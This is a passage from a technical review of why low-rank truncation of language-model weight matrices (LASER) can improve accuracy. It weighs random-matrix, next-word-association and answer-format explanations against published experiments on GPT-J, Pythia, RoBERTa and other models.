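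A singular value inside the interval may not be random, because a weak learned component can also produce a value there. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, give the condition for a learned component to stand out in a square matrix of width $N$ whose random entries have variance $g/N$. The interval's upper edge is $2\sqrt{g}$, and a component of strength $\theta$ produces a singular value above it only if $\theta > \sqrt{g}$. That singular value is close to $\theta + g/\theta$. With $g = 1$, a component of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of about 2.17, just above the edge at 2. A component of strength 0.8 produces no outlier, so a rule that deletes everything below the edge would delete most of it.

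This matters for the claim that truncation uncovers weakly learned facts. If a rare fact were a weak component of the truncated matrix, truncation would remove it early. Since truncation helps with rare facts, their traces must be in the leading components of that matrix or elsewhere in the model.

The law is also exact only in the limit of infinitely large matrices. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) warns that a threshold can classify random components as signal in finite matrices, and so keep too many. It proposes checking a threshold by measuring the cosine similarity between the low-rank matrix and the signal it is meant to recover, which requires an estimate of that signal.

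### Pruning by the Marchenko–Pastur edge

Berlyand and colleagues tested their rule in 2023 on small image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 40 epochs (passes through the training images). Every seven epochs, they fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law to each weight matrix and, if the fit was good enough, deleted a share of the singular values below the law's upper edge. The share grew as training went on. Without pruning, most of the networks reached about 70% accuracy on test images, and one reached 85%. With pruning, all of them reached about 98.5% and ended with 43% to 49% fewer parameters. On Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, accuracy rose from 65–70% to about 89% with pruning.

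These gains are much larger than most of LASER's, but they do not support the same explanation. Accuracy barely changed when the networks were pruned and rose during later training. The pruned MNIST networks also fitted their training images far better, with a training loss below 0.02, compared with 0.57 to 1.32 for the normal networks. Berlyand and colleagues conclude that pruning simplifies the loss landscape, which makes good weights easier for training to find. LASER involves no further training, so its gains can't arise this way.

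The unpruned networks are also a weak baseline. A plain fully connected network normally reaches about 98% on MNIST, so those stuck at 70% had trained badly. Berlyand and colleagues say that other designs may be easier to train than theirs, which applies a nonlinear function even to the final scores. When they gave one unpruned Fashion MNIST network as much computing time as its pruned counterpart, it closed most of the gap, reaching about 84% compared with 89.7% for the pruned network.

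They also found that it was better to keep some small singular values than to delete them all. Deleting them all could leave the network unable to learn enough, and they attribute the apparent benefit of keeping some to the randomness this preserves. This finding is some evidence against the assumption that $R$ never improves accuracy.

The 2026 paper extends the work to modern image models and is more cautious. It presents the split into $R$ and $S$ as a modelling device and does not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. The reason for caution is that the law fits some matrices much better than others, even within the same model. In one matrix from a trained vision transformer, 99.73% of the spectrum fell in the random-looking bulk and the law fitted almost perfectly, but in another matrix from that transformer the figure was 73% and the fit was poor.

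Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues also compared the direct rule with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest individual weights. The unpruned vision transformer was 85.11% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. At 50% sparsity and after brief fine-tuning, accuracy was 82.57% with the direct rule and 81.67% with magnitude pruning. The law evidently helps to choose what to remove, but removing that much still lowered accuracy. At 5% sparsity both methods scored 85.21%, a gain of a tenth of a point that may come from the fine-tuning. The researchers call the direct rule "too coarse" for these models and get better results by using the law to decide how much to prune in each layer, then restoring some of the deleted weights.

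Some practitioners apply the same law to LASER. In *Open Code*, the makers of an altered language model say that they use Marchenko–Pastur to set the cut-off for singular values and search from the top layers downwards. Setting the cut-off this way would avoid testing many retained fractions for each matrix. However, the makers do not compare the result on benchmarks with the unmodified model or with a model whose rank was chosen by validation accuracy.

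*Spectrum* (Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, 2024), from the same group of practitioners, reports controlled results for a different use of the law. The method divides the sum of the singular values above the threshold by the sum of those below it, then fine-tunes only the layers where this signal-to-noise ratio is highest. On Llama 3 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), this often matched fine-tuning the whole model. The experiment tests which layers to train, not whether deleting the components below the threshold would improve anything.

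Hartford and colleagues describe LASER as a denoising process, but they say low singular values may reflect noise, less important information or less frequent terms in the data. They warn that deleting these values could suppress factual knowledge. If these values do reflect less frequent terms, LASER's gains on rare facts become harder to explain.

### Three meanings of "noise"

In a recorded Microsoft talk, *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER*, Misra says that LASER can be seen as denoising because it removes "erroneous information". Erroneous information is very different from the random matrix $R$. "Noise" can mean randomness left over from the start of training, overfitting to chance patterns in the training text, or a learned signal that happens to hurt performance on the task at hand. The evidence supports some of these meanings better than others.

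Random residue explains why truncation is so often harmless, but not why it helps. A random matrix spreads its output thinly over all directions. If a random square matrix of width 4,096 has entries of variance 1/4,096, a bound in the 2026 paper implies that no single entry of its output is likely to exceed about 13% of the input's length. The same paper also contains a proof that, under certain conditions, deleting $R$ lowers the training objective. But the guaranteed improvement comes from the objective's penalty on large weights, and the prediction loss barely changes. A fixed random matrix could still raise the probability of some token by chance, especially when many prompts resemble one another, but that would not explain why the token is so often one of the most common words in English.

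If the deleted components were random noise, the best place to cut would also depend on the matrix and not on the questions. In LASER's search, however, the best cut differed between tasks. In Llama 2, the best truncations for HotPotQA and WikidataQA were both in the input matrix of layer 27, but the first kept 20% of the maximum rank and the second kept 1%. The best truncations for FEVER and TruthfulQA were both in the input matrix of layer 30, and kept 20% and 5%. Several of the gains were small, so some of this variation may be luck in the search, but it does not support a single boundary between signal and noise.

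The gains also do not seem to come from the matrices that look most random. Staats and colleagues found that in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1, the attention-output matrices stayed closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law than the query matrices. In the blocks they examined most closely, Pythia's feed-forward matrices clearly departed from it. In GPT-J, LASER helped little when applied to attention matrices and much more when applied to feed-forward ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. A direct test would keep each trailing singular value in GPT-J but replace its input and output directions with random ones. If the model still answered "the", the content of the trailing components would not matter. Sharma and colleagues do not report such a test.

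If the trailing components produce the wrong answers of the right type in the reverse experiment, they are not random, because answering with a language when the prompt asks for one takes learning. If the rest of the model produces those answers, the trailing components could still be random residue, though the steady preference for common words would be hard to explain that way.

Ash's suggestion in the podcast is closer to overfitting. He points out that some training text is noisy or low-quality and that it might be better to remove it before training. He wonders whether truncating the model is roughly equivalent to removing that text. Sreeram and colleagues also appeal to overfitting, but add that different groups of a matrix's rows may need separate treatment.

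Truncation slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity on text the model had not trained on, so on balance the deleted components had been helping its predictions. Removing patterns fitted to accidents of the training text should have lowered perplexity, so such overfitting can't be the main thing that truncation removes. Overfitting could still explain some individual errors, because an average can hide improvements on a minority of tokens.

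The rise in perplexity is also evidence against random residue, though less decisive, because the other weights trained alongside any surviving randomness and may have adapted to it. Deleting it could then do some damage even if it contained no information.

The results fit best with the view that the deleted components carry a learned signal that lowers accuracy on this task. Such a signal would account for the systematic preference for generic words, the rise in perplexity after truncation, and the way the best cut varies with the task. But the deleted components are then noise only relative to a particular set of questions. Any deletion that raises accuracy on a task removes noise in this sense, so calling it "denoising" explains little until the signal is identified. Sharma and colleagues leave open why trailing components accumulate wrong answers during training and why this happens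 in late feed-forward layers. It is puzzling that training did not remove these answers if they are errors, but less so if they are good predictions for ordinary text, where "of" often comes before "the".

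## The view that truncation removes common next-word associations

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed that the learned signal that truncation removes consists of common next-word associations, such as "the" after "of". The revised paper appeared at ICLR 2025 as *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. On their account, feed-forward layers learn next-word associations early in training, and attention layers later learn to use the rest of the context. Truncating a feed-forward matrix weakens the associations and leaves the use of context mostly intact.

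Chen and colleagues define a next-word association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, and "reasoning" as any prediction that depends on several tokens, which may be far apart. After "John gave a book to", the last token alone makes "the" a good guess. If Mary appeared earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better guess, but the model can find it only by using the context. This sense of reasoning is very broad, since it includes copying a name. They call the distinction a simplification.

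### The noisy recall task

To study the two kinds of prediction separately, Chen and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew exactly which tokens each one required. It has 65 ordinary tokens, which are the characters in a small collection of Shakespeare, and one extra token that plays the part of "the". One of the ordinary tokens serves as a trigger, $q$. They generate each training sequence as follows:

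1. Pick a correct token $c$ at random from the 65.
2. Write one character after another, choosing each according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare.
3. Whenever $q$ comes up, write $c$ next with probability $1-\alpha$, or the generic token $g$ with probability $\alpha$.
4. End on $q$ and ask the model for the next token, which follows the same rule as in step 3.

A sequence might contain "q m", later "q g", then "q m" again, and end with "q". The correct token $c$ is "m" in this example. Because $c$ changes from one sequence to the next, the model has to infer it from what followed "q" earlier. The generic token, "g", is always the same, so the model can predict it without using the context.

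A transformer can find $c$ with an induction head, which takes two attention layers. The first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. At the final $q$, the second layer attends mostly to positions just after an earlier $q$ and copies the tokens there. The task without the generic token comes from an earlier paper, *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023). In that version too, a model whose layers were all trained together was faster to learn which characters usually follow which than to learn the induction head.

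Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with $\alpha = 0.5$. Within about five training steps, it gave nearly all the probability to the generic token. It then learned to find the correct token, and eventually gave each of the two about half the probability, which is the best possible prediction for this data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.98.

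Each layer adds to the token scores. Attention raises the score of $c$ and the second feed-forward layer raises the score of $g$, so the two end up roughly equal. Without the feed-forward layer, only $c$ has a high score. When Chen and colleagues fed the trigger's vector directly into that layer, it also gave the generic token a high score. This is better evidence of storage than a deletion alone because it shows that the layer can produce the prediction without attention.

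However, the layer gave the generic token $g$ a high score for every input token tested, not just the trigger $q$. Nothing in training discouraged this, because the loss counted only the prediction after the final $q$. The layer may therefore have learned a general preference for $g$ rather than an association between $q$ and $g$. The theory concerns associations with the last token, but the experiment cannot distinguish such an association from a general preference.

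The location of the generic prediction also depends on the architecture. In the main experiment, each of the two feed-forward layers had two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and removing the first layer made the model predict the generic token more often. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second feed-forward layer with a single matrix, removing either layer helped, and removing the first helped more. In a model with no feed-forward layers, moderately truncating an attention matrix in the first layer ($\rho = 0.05$) helped a little, but truncating it severely ($\rho = 0.01$) destroyed the model's performance.

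Results were more consistent on a harder version of the task, in which two different tokens follow the trigger and the model has to choose the one that appears less often. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved accuracy in models with three to seven layers. With a different training algorithm, truncating that layer's input matrix to $\rho = 0.01$ improved the three- and four-layer models, while the five-layer model failed to train properly.

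Most of these experiments involve removing a whole layer, so they do little to explain why the generic prediction should be in a matrix's trailing components. But they are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' observation that removing a late layer completely can improve GPT-J's answers.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the generic token first

Theorem 1 explains the early lead of the generic token in a simplified model, with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer that consists of a single matrix. All the trainable weights start at zero, and the theorem describes the model after one step of gradient descent. It measures how strongly each layer favours the generic token by a margin $\Delta$, the score the layer gives to $g$ minus the highest score it gives to any ordinary token. For a vocabulary of $N$ ordinary tokens, and given enough training sequences,

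$$\Delta_{\text{feed-forward}} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad \Delta_{\text{attention}} \approx \eta_v\,\frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates of the two layers. With $N = 65$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and both learning rates equal to 1, the margins are 0.5 and about 0.008.

With all its weights at zero, the model gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of 1.5%. A gradient step raises the scores of tokens that are the right answer more often than the model predicted and lowers the others. The generic token is the right answer 50% of the time, and each ordinary token only 0.8% of the time. Both layers therefore raise the generic token's score, but the effect is much larger in the feed-forward layer because its input is always the vector for $q$, so what it learns from one sequence applies fully to the next. The untrained attention layer averages the vectors of all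 the tokens in the sequence. If ordinary tokens are equally common, the averages from two long sequences have a dot product of only about $1/N$, so most of what the layer learns from one does not carry over to the other.

The theorem shows only that the feed-forward layer learns to predict the generic token before attention does. Chen and colleagues note that attention can also learn to do so reliably if it has a number of training sequences proportional to $N$ and a learning rate $N$ times larger.

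Theorem 2 describes what attention learns next. Once the feed-forward layer gives the generic token its correct probability, $\alpha$, the only remaining errors are in predicting which ordinary token is correct. Attending to earlier copies of the correct token reduces those errors, while attending to the generic token does not. After one more gradient step, attention gives more weight to positions that follow a trigger and, among those, favors the correct token over the generic one. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained a model without the generic token and then introduced it. The model first attended to every token that had followed a trigger, and later only to the correct ones.

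The proof of Theorem 2 assumes unlimited data and an $\alpha$ of at most about 0.38, so it does not cover the main experiment, where $\alpha$ was 0.5. A related argument in the appendix depends on the generic token being rarer in the sequence than ordinary tokens, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion would reverse if it were more common. This seriously limits the argument as an account of English, where "the" is more common than almost any name or place a model might need to copy.

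Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, object that transformers are not trained in a single gradient step. They analyse a modified version of the task over many steps. In their model too, the feed-forward layer learns to predict the generic token and attention learns to predict the correct one, and the loss converges to its lowest possible value. But the guarantee covers only transformers whose weight matrices have a prescribed form. They also prove that, in the task without a generic token, an unconstrained query-key matrix does not always converge to that form. Their work makes it more plausible that full training produces this division of labour, but does not prove it for ordinary transformers.

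### When the smallest component holds the generic token

Theorem 3 is closer to LASER because it involves truncating a matrix rather than removing a layer. It concerns a model without feed-forward layers, in which an attention value matrix must handle both kinds of prediction. Chen and colleagues reduce this to a single matrix $W$ that takes the correct token as input and outputs scores for the next token. They train it to give probability $1-\alpha$ to the correct token and $\alpha$ to the generic token.

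The theorem covers the case with two ordinary tokens, A and B. The columns of $W$ stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the scores of A, B and the generic token. If training starts from zero, $W$ always has the form

$$W = \beta_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} + \beta_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece distinguishes A from B and does not affect the generic token. The second sets the generic token's score relative to the other two tokens and is the same for both inputs. Their singular values are $2\beta_1$ and $\sqrt{12}\,|\beta_2|$.

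For input A, the scores of A, B and the generic token are $\beta_1+\beta_2$, $-\beta_1+\beta_2$ and $-2\beta_2$. As training continues, $\beta_1$ grows without limit, because the model should never answer B. A's score minus the generic token's score, $\beta_1 + 3\beta_2$, approaches $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which gives the two tokens their correct probabilities.

Take $\alpha = 0.3$, so that A's lead approaches $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and suppose that training has reached $\beta_1 = 3$. Then $\beta_2 \approx -0.72$, and the singular values are 6 and about 2.5. The scores for input A are 2.28 for A, −3.72 for B and 1.44 for the generic token. Truncating $W$ to rank one deletes the second piece and changes the scores to 3, −3 and 0. After the softmax, the probabilities are:

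| Output | Full matrix | Rank one |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Generic token | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The generic token's probability in the truncated model falls towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the training time, while in the full model it stays at 0.3.

The theorem covers values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and Chen and colleagues found the same result in experiments with any value below 0.4. The full model already gives the correct token the higher probability in that range, so the theorem explains a change in probability but not the switch from "the" to a correct answer that raises accuracy in LASER. The same arithmetic would produce a switch for a larger $\alpha$, although the theorem does not cover that case. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta_1 = 3$, the full matrix gives the generic token a probability of 0.60 and the correct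 one 0.40, while the rank-one version gives the correct one 0.95.

A bigger difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues write that the result is easy to extend beyond two tokens, but in an appendix they say that with many tokens the generic piece may not have the smallest singular value. Extending the algebra suggests that this is the usual outcome of long training. With $N$ ordinary tokens, one piece sets the generic token's score and $N-1$ equally strong pieces distinguish the ordinary tokens. As training continues, the singular value of the generic piece divided by that of each of the others approaches

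$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

This is 0.58 for two tokens, 1 for three, 1.34 for four and almost 8 for 65. With four or more tokens, the generic piece eventually becomes the leading one, so truncation would keep the generic token and delete the correct answers. Chen and colleagues' simulation used three tokens and $\alpha = 0.03$. In that setting, deleting the third component usually helped.

Theorem 3 also concerns an attention matrix in a model without feed-forward layers, whereas LASER's gains come almost entirely from feed-forward matrices. Theorem 1 offers a reason for the generic prediction to be in a feed-forward layer, and Theorem 3 shows how it could be in a trailing component of an attention matrix. Neither explains why the trailing components of a late feed-forward matrix should favour "the", so the evidence for that has to come from real models.

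### Pythia-1B

Chen and colleagues chose the Pythia models, a family released in 2023, because its makers published many checkpoints, copies of each model saved at different points in training. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", they truncated the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-1B to 1.25% of its maximum rank. The five most probable next tokens changed as follows:

| | the | Spain | a | southern | northern |
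|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| After truncation | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

After truncation, "the" and "a" almost disappeared, and "Spain" became the top answer. The two generic words together lost 0.54 of the probability and "Spain" gained 0.22, so most of what they lost went to other tokens. This is what one would expect if truncation mainly suppressed generic words and let everything else rise. But the rise wasn't uniform, since "Spain" rose by a factor of 3.8 and "southern" and "northern" by a factor of only about two.

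The original model continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", so it could produce the right country a few words later, and "the" was a reasonable start to that answer. Truncation made the country the first word of the continuation. Lengthening the prompt so that it ends in "the country of" has the same effect.

In Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, truncation again greatly reduced the probability of "the" relative to the correct answers on 20 more factual prompts, such as "The Great Wall is located in". All of these prompts end in a preposition, after which "the" is a natural next word. Prompts whose last token rarely comes before a generic word would be a good test of the next-word view, because truncation should help much less on them if the view is right.

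They also used the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. They wrote "a store" to keep "the" out of the context. Across 100 such sentences, the original Pythia-1B gave the correct name 2.3 times the probability of "the". Truncating one feed-forward input matrix increased the ratio to 12.3. GPT-2 Small ranked "Mary" first for the example sentence, followed by "them", "the" and "John". Truncating the input matrix in layer 9, 10 or 11 of its 12 layers reduced the probability of "the" and "them", neither of which appears in the prompt.

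As in Theorem 3, the correct name was already ahead of "the" on average, so these results mostly show a wider lead rather than newly correct answers. Chen and colleagues also searched for the best layer and retained fraction separately for each task and describe no separate test questions, so the exact ratios probably overstate the effect somewhat. The search is less likely to have produced the overall pattern by luck, since the same kind of word lost probability in several models and on two tasks.

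In the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B, all tokens had similar scores on the indirect-object task. Between about step 10 and step 1,000, the model consistently answered "the" and gave the two names almost equal probability. The correct name began to gain after 500 steps, and after 2,000 the model preferred it to both the other name and "the". Truncation began to help only then, by increasing the correct name's lead. On the "Madrid" prompt, the model also learned "the" early and "Spain" later.

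To check that this was not specific to one prompt, Chen and colleagues tested 30 prepositions on their own and 40 unfinished sentences ending in a preposition. In three sizes of Pythia, "the" became one of the top predictions after about ten steps. But "the" is so common that a model might learn to predict it after every word before it learns anything about prepositions. They tested no inputs ending in other kinds of words, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

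Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, provide independent evidence that next-word associations persist in fully trained models. They looked for a small set of a model's parameters that, with all the others set to zero, reproduces bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. In Pythia-1B, keeping 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with the true bigram statistics. Such subnetworks matched these statistics best around training step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did, and were still present at the end of training. This fits the idea that associations learned early can remain in a model after its predictions come to make better use of context.

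The location of these parameters fits Chen and colleagues' theory less well. In the finished Pythia-1B, 82% of them were in feed-forward layers, as the theory would suggest, but they were concentrated in the first layer, whereas truncation helps most in late ones. Deleting the bigram subnetwork also severely damaged the model's predictions, while truncating a late matrix in GPT-J made its general predictions only slightly worse.

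LASER therefore can't be removing the model's main store of next-word associations. A late layer might instead strengthen a generic prediction that earlier layers have already made, and truncation would remove that strengthening. The two sets of results are compatible, because Chang and Bergen identify parameters that are enough to produce bigram predictions, and other parameters may also contribute. Their search also favoured the first layer in untrained models with random weights, so the concentration in that layer may partly reflect the architecture and the search method.

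### A habit, not a fact

If Chen and colleagues are right, LASER helps to locate a common next-word association, because the components it deletes push the model towards "the". The improvement in the model's answers doesn't show where it stores the fact that Madrid is in Spain. In the noisy recall task, the correct answer is in the prompt, not in the weights, and attention copies it.

Factual questions are different because "Spain" does not appear in "Madrid is located in", so the model has to get it from its weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this as retrieving a stored association, but they class it as reasoning because the model has to combine a subject with a relation, and the last token alone would suggest "the". But other researchers have found evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, and Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang list factual knowledge alongside "to the"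 among the things these layers seem to hold. If the same layers hold both, the contrast between feed-forward layers and attention gives no reason to expect that truncating a feed-forward matrix will remove common next-word associations but keep facts.

Chen and colleagues' definition also becomes unstable in a model's later layers, where attention has already moved information about Madrid into the vector at the last position. They say their argument extends to associations that depend on this whole vector, not just on the last token. But that definition makes "Spain" an association too, because a late feed-forward layer could produce it from the vector in the same way that it produces "the".

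The account could still work if earlier layers retrieve the fact and late layers add the common next-word association, or if a late matrix stores the fact in its leading components and the association in its trailing ones. Either assumption would fit the results for GPT-J and Pythia, but neither follows from the three theorems. Only the second implies that the truncated matrix stores the fact.

The next-word view also has difficulty explaining the results when Sharma and colleagues kept only the trailing components. It accounts for the generic words GPT-J produced, but not for wrong answers such as "Portuguese", unless the rest of the model supplied them. The prompt for that answer ended in "is", which does not indicate that the answer should be a language.

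The next-word view also explains some of LASER's gains much better than others. It best explains GPT-J's gain on CounterFact, where an opening "the" counted as a mistake. It is less convincing for WikidataQA, where GPT-J improved even though it could output "the" before the answer. It can't directly explain GPT-J's largest gain, on Bios Gender, because that test compared only "male" and "female", and lowering the probability of "the" doesn't change which of them is more likely.

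## The view that truncation fits the model to a task's answer format

Sreeram and colleagues argue that a truncation mostly adapts the model to a dataset's question phrasing and answer format. This could explain the gains on both Bios Gender and CounterFact. A CounterFact prompt is an unfinished sentence that should continue with a single name, and a Bios Gender prompt ends with "The person is" and should continue with one of two words. The model may have the information it needs and still fail because it answers in some other form.

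Some questions are hard to answer correctly without knowing what kind of answer the dataset uses. Sreeram and colleagues quote a CounterFact prompt that begins with an irrelevant sentence about someone joining a football club and continues "The Tracy Morgan show was released on". The expected answer is "NBC", although a date would complete the sentence at least as well.

The search can also transfer very little information from the labelled questions to the model. For GPT-J, LASER picks one of 504 truncations or none, and a choice among 505 options carries at most nine bits. That is far too little to add 5,700 facts to a model, but it is enough to select a change that affects thousands of answers in the same way.

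### Choosing a matrix by its gradients

Sreeram and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, wanted to avoid testing every feed-forward matrix. Their method estimates how the model's loss $L$ on a small set of questions would respond to a change in each singular value. It starts from the gradient $G = \partial L/\partial W$, a matrix of the same shape as $W$ whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Raising $\sigma_i$ by a small amount adds that amount of $u_i v_i^\top$ to $W$, so the chain rule gives

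$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i.$$

Deleting component $i$ reduces $\sigma_i$ to zero. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

$$\Delta L \approx -\sigma_i\, g_i,$$

and truncating the matrix to rank $r$ changes it by the sum of these terms over all $i > r$. If $\sigma_i = 0.5$ and $g_i = 0.02$, deletion lowers the loss by about 0.01. If $g_i = -0.02$, deletion raises it by the same amount. So deletion should help when $g_i$ is positive.

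The preprint gives the opposite rule. It defines $g_i$ as above, with $L$ as a loss, but says that large negative values suggest pruning a component and positive values suggest keeping it. The method accordingly adds up the negative values among the last twenty $g_i$ of each matrix and shortlists the five matrices with the most negative totals. The conference slides by Sreeram and colleagues say only that gradients "pushing the singular values towards zero" indicate good reductions, which is correct but doesn't specify a sign. There seems to be no public code that would show which sign the experiments used.

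The method may be sound and only its description wrong. The text may use "gradient" to mean the step that gradient descent would take, which is proportional to $-g_i$. Or the code may compute a log-likelihood, which training increases, instead of a loss.

Even if the experiments followed the rule as written, the accuracy figures would still be valid, because the gradients only produce a shortlist. Sreeram and colleagues then truncate each shortlisted matrix at nine levels and choose by accuracy. A reversed rule might also produce a reasonable shortlist, if matrices with strongly negative gradients tend to have strongly positive ones too. But the claim that the gradients identify harmful components would no longer hold. In the matrix chosen for FEVER, ten of the twenty most negative gradients belonged to the twenty smallest of the 4,096 components, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.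 Read literally, those gradients mean that strengthening the smallest components would reduce the loss.

The first-order estimate has two other limits, whatever its sign. It is accurate for small changes, but GPT-J's best truncations in one of the group's full searches kept only about 4% of the maximum rank on average. It also predicts loss, while LASER selects by accuracy. The results suggest that this second difference matters. The gradient shortlist led to a truncation at least as accurate as the one from the full search on the five tasks where LASER lowers GPT-J's loss, but to a less accurate one on the three tasks where LASER raises it. On those three, using the shortlist instead of the full search reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 81.0% on Bios Gender and from 82.1% to 77.9% on Bios Profession, but only from 56.2% to 55.9% on FEVER.

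### Results with 100 examples

The group's final method uses 100 labelled questions to compute the gradients and compare the candidate truncations. The search can also truncate blocks of a matrix's rows separately. The table compares the method's accuracy on the held-out 80% of each dataset with that of the unmodified model and of LASER.

| Task | GPT-J unmodified | LASER | 100 examples | RoBERTa unmodified | LASER | 100 examples |
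|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| FEVER | 50.2 | 56.2 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 62.2 | 37.1 | 41.8 | 37.1 |
| Bios Gender | 70.9 | 97.5 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
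| Bios Profession | 75.6 | 82.1 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |

For GPT-J, the method needed on average 52 times less computation than LASER, ranging from 10 times less on Epistemic Reasoning, the smallest dataset, to 93 times less on CounterFact, the largest. (The paper's conclusion describes the speed-up as "up to 52×", but 52 is the average.) For RoBERTa, it needed about 20 times less.

The abstract reports gains of up to 24.6 points. The largest gain comes from a slower version with a full search, which scored 62.9% on Epistemic Reasoning, compared with 38.3% for LASER. A model could also score 62.9% by giving every question the same label. Averaged over all eight tasks, the 100-example method beats LASER on GPT-J by 0.95 points, but it is 2.3 points worse when Epistemic Reasoning is excluded.

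A cleaner test of the number of examples keeps LASER's full list of candidates and uses 100 random questions only to choose among them. This gave most of the benefit of searching with a fifth of each dataset. GPT-J's average gain over the unmodified model, again leaving out Epistemic Reasoning, was 8.2 points with 100 questions and 9.2 points with the larger sample.

Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to prompting style. The cues that define a format, such as "Is this statement true or false?", recur in every example, while the facts change. If the search only has to find a truncation that suits the format, further examples add little information. The researchers make an exception for very broad tasks such as open-domain question answering.

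But 100 questions would also be enough to detect a large improvement in knowledge. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of at most five points, so a sample of that size will usually reveal a gain of 11 points on CounterFact or 27 on Bios Gender, whatever the cause, but will often miss a gain of six points. This matches the result on FEVER, where the choice based on 100 questions reached only 50.4%.

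The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix doesn't depend on format either. It uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that, with probability at least 0.9, the average of 100 randomly chosen gradient vectors lies within a squared distance of $0.1\,\sigma^2$ of the average over the whole dataset, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vectors. This holds for any set of vectors. With only 80 examples, the gradient signal had apparently not settled yet. The best matrix for Bios Gender dropped from the top five to sixth place, and GPT-J's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.5%.

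The matrices that the searches selected are better evidence for the format view. When Sreeram and colleagues searched all of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices with the block method, the best one was in the last layer, 27, for all three tasks with open-ended answers, and between layers 7 and 18 for all five tasks with fixed labels. Their two faster searches split the tasks the same way. FEVER is the most informative case because it tests facts from Wikipedia, as CounterFact does, but asks for "true" or "false". If truncation worked by uncovering facts, one would expect the two tasks to favour similar layers, but the best matrix for FEVER was in layer 10 in the full search and layer 6 in the faster ones.

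This is only suggestive, because RoBERTa shows no such division and very different truncations can work almost equally well. When Sreeram and colleagues truncated whole matrices for FEVER, the full search and the gradient shortlist produced different truncations with accuracies only 0.3 points apart.

### Examples and prompts as alternatives to truncation

If truncation helps by fitting the model to a format, showing the format in the prompt should make truncation less useful. Chen and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they had a different explanation in mind. They placed one, two, four or eight worked examples before each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. All three models date from 2024 and are newer than those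 in the original LASER experiments. The table shows accuracy without and with truncation.

| Worked examples | Phi-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 44.7 → 46.1 | 72.6 → 73.6 |
| 2 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 74.7 → 75.6 |
| 4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 78.5 → 77.7 |
| 8 | 82.7 → 82.3 | 56.0 → 53.8 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models when they were given one or two examples and hurt all three when they were given four or eight. Apart from Phi-3's gain of 10.1 points, the differences are small. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point. The consistent direction of the effect across models is more convincing than any one of the smaller differences.

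Extra examples also raised accuracy much more than truncation did. A second example raised Phi-3's accuracy by 16.2 points without changing its weights. Worked examples show how to set out the steps and present the result, though they don't contain the answer to the next problem. A program normally scores GSM8K by extracting a final number from the model's text, so it can mark a correct calculation wrong if the answer ends in an unexpected way. It would help to know how many of Phi-3's wrong answers with one example contained the right number in the working.

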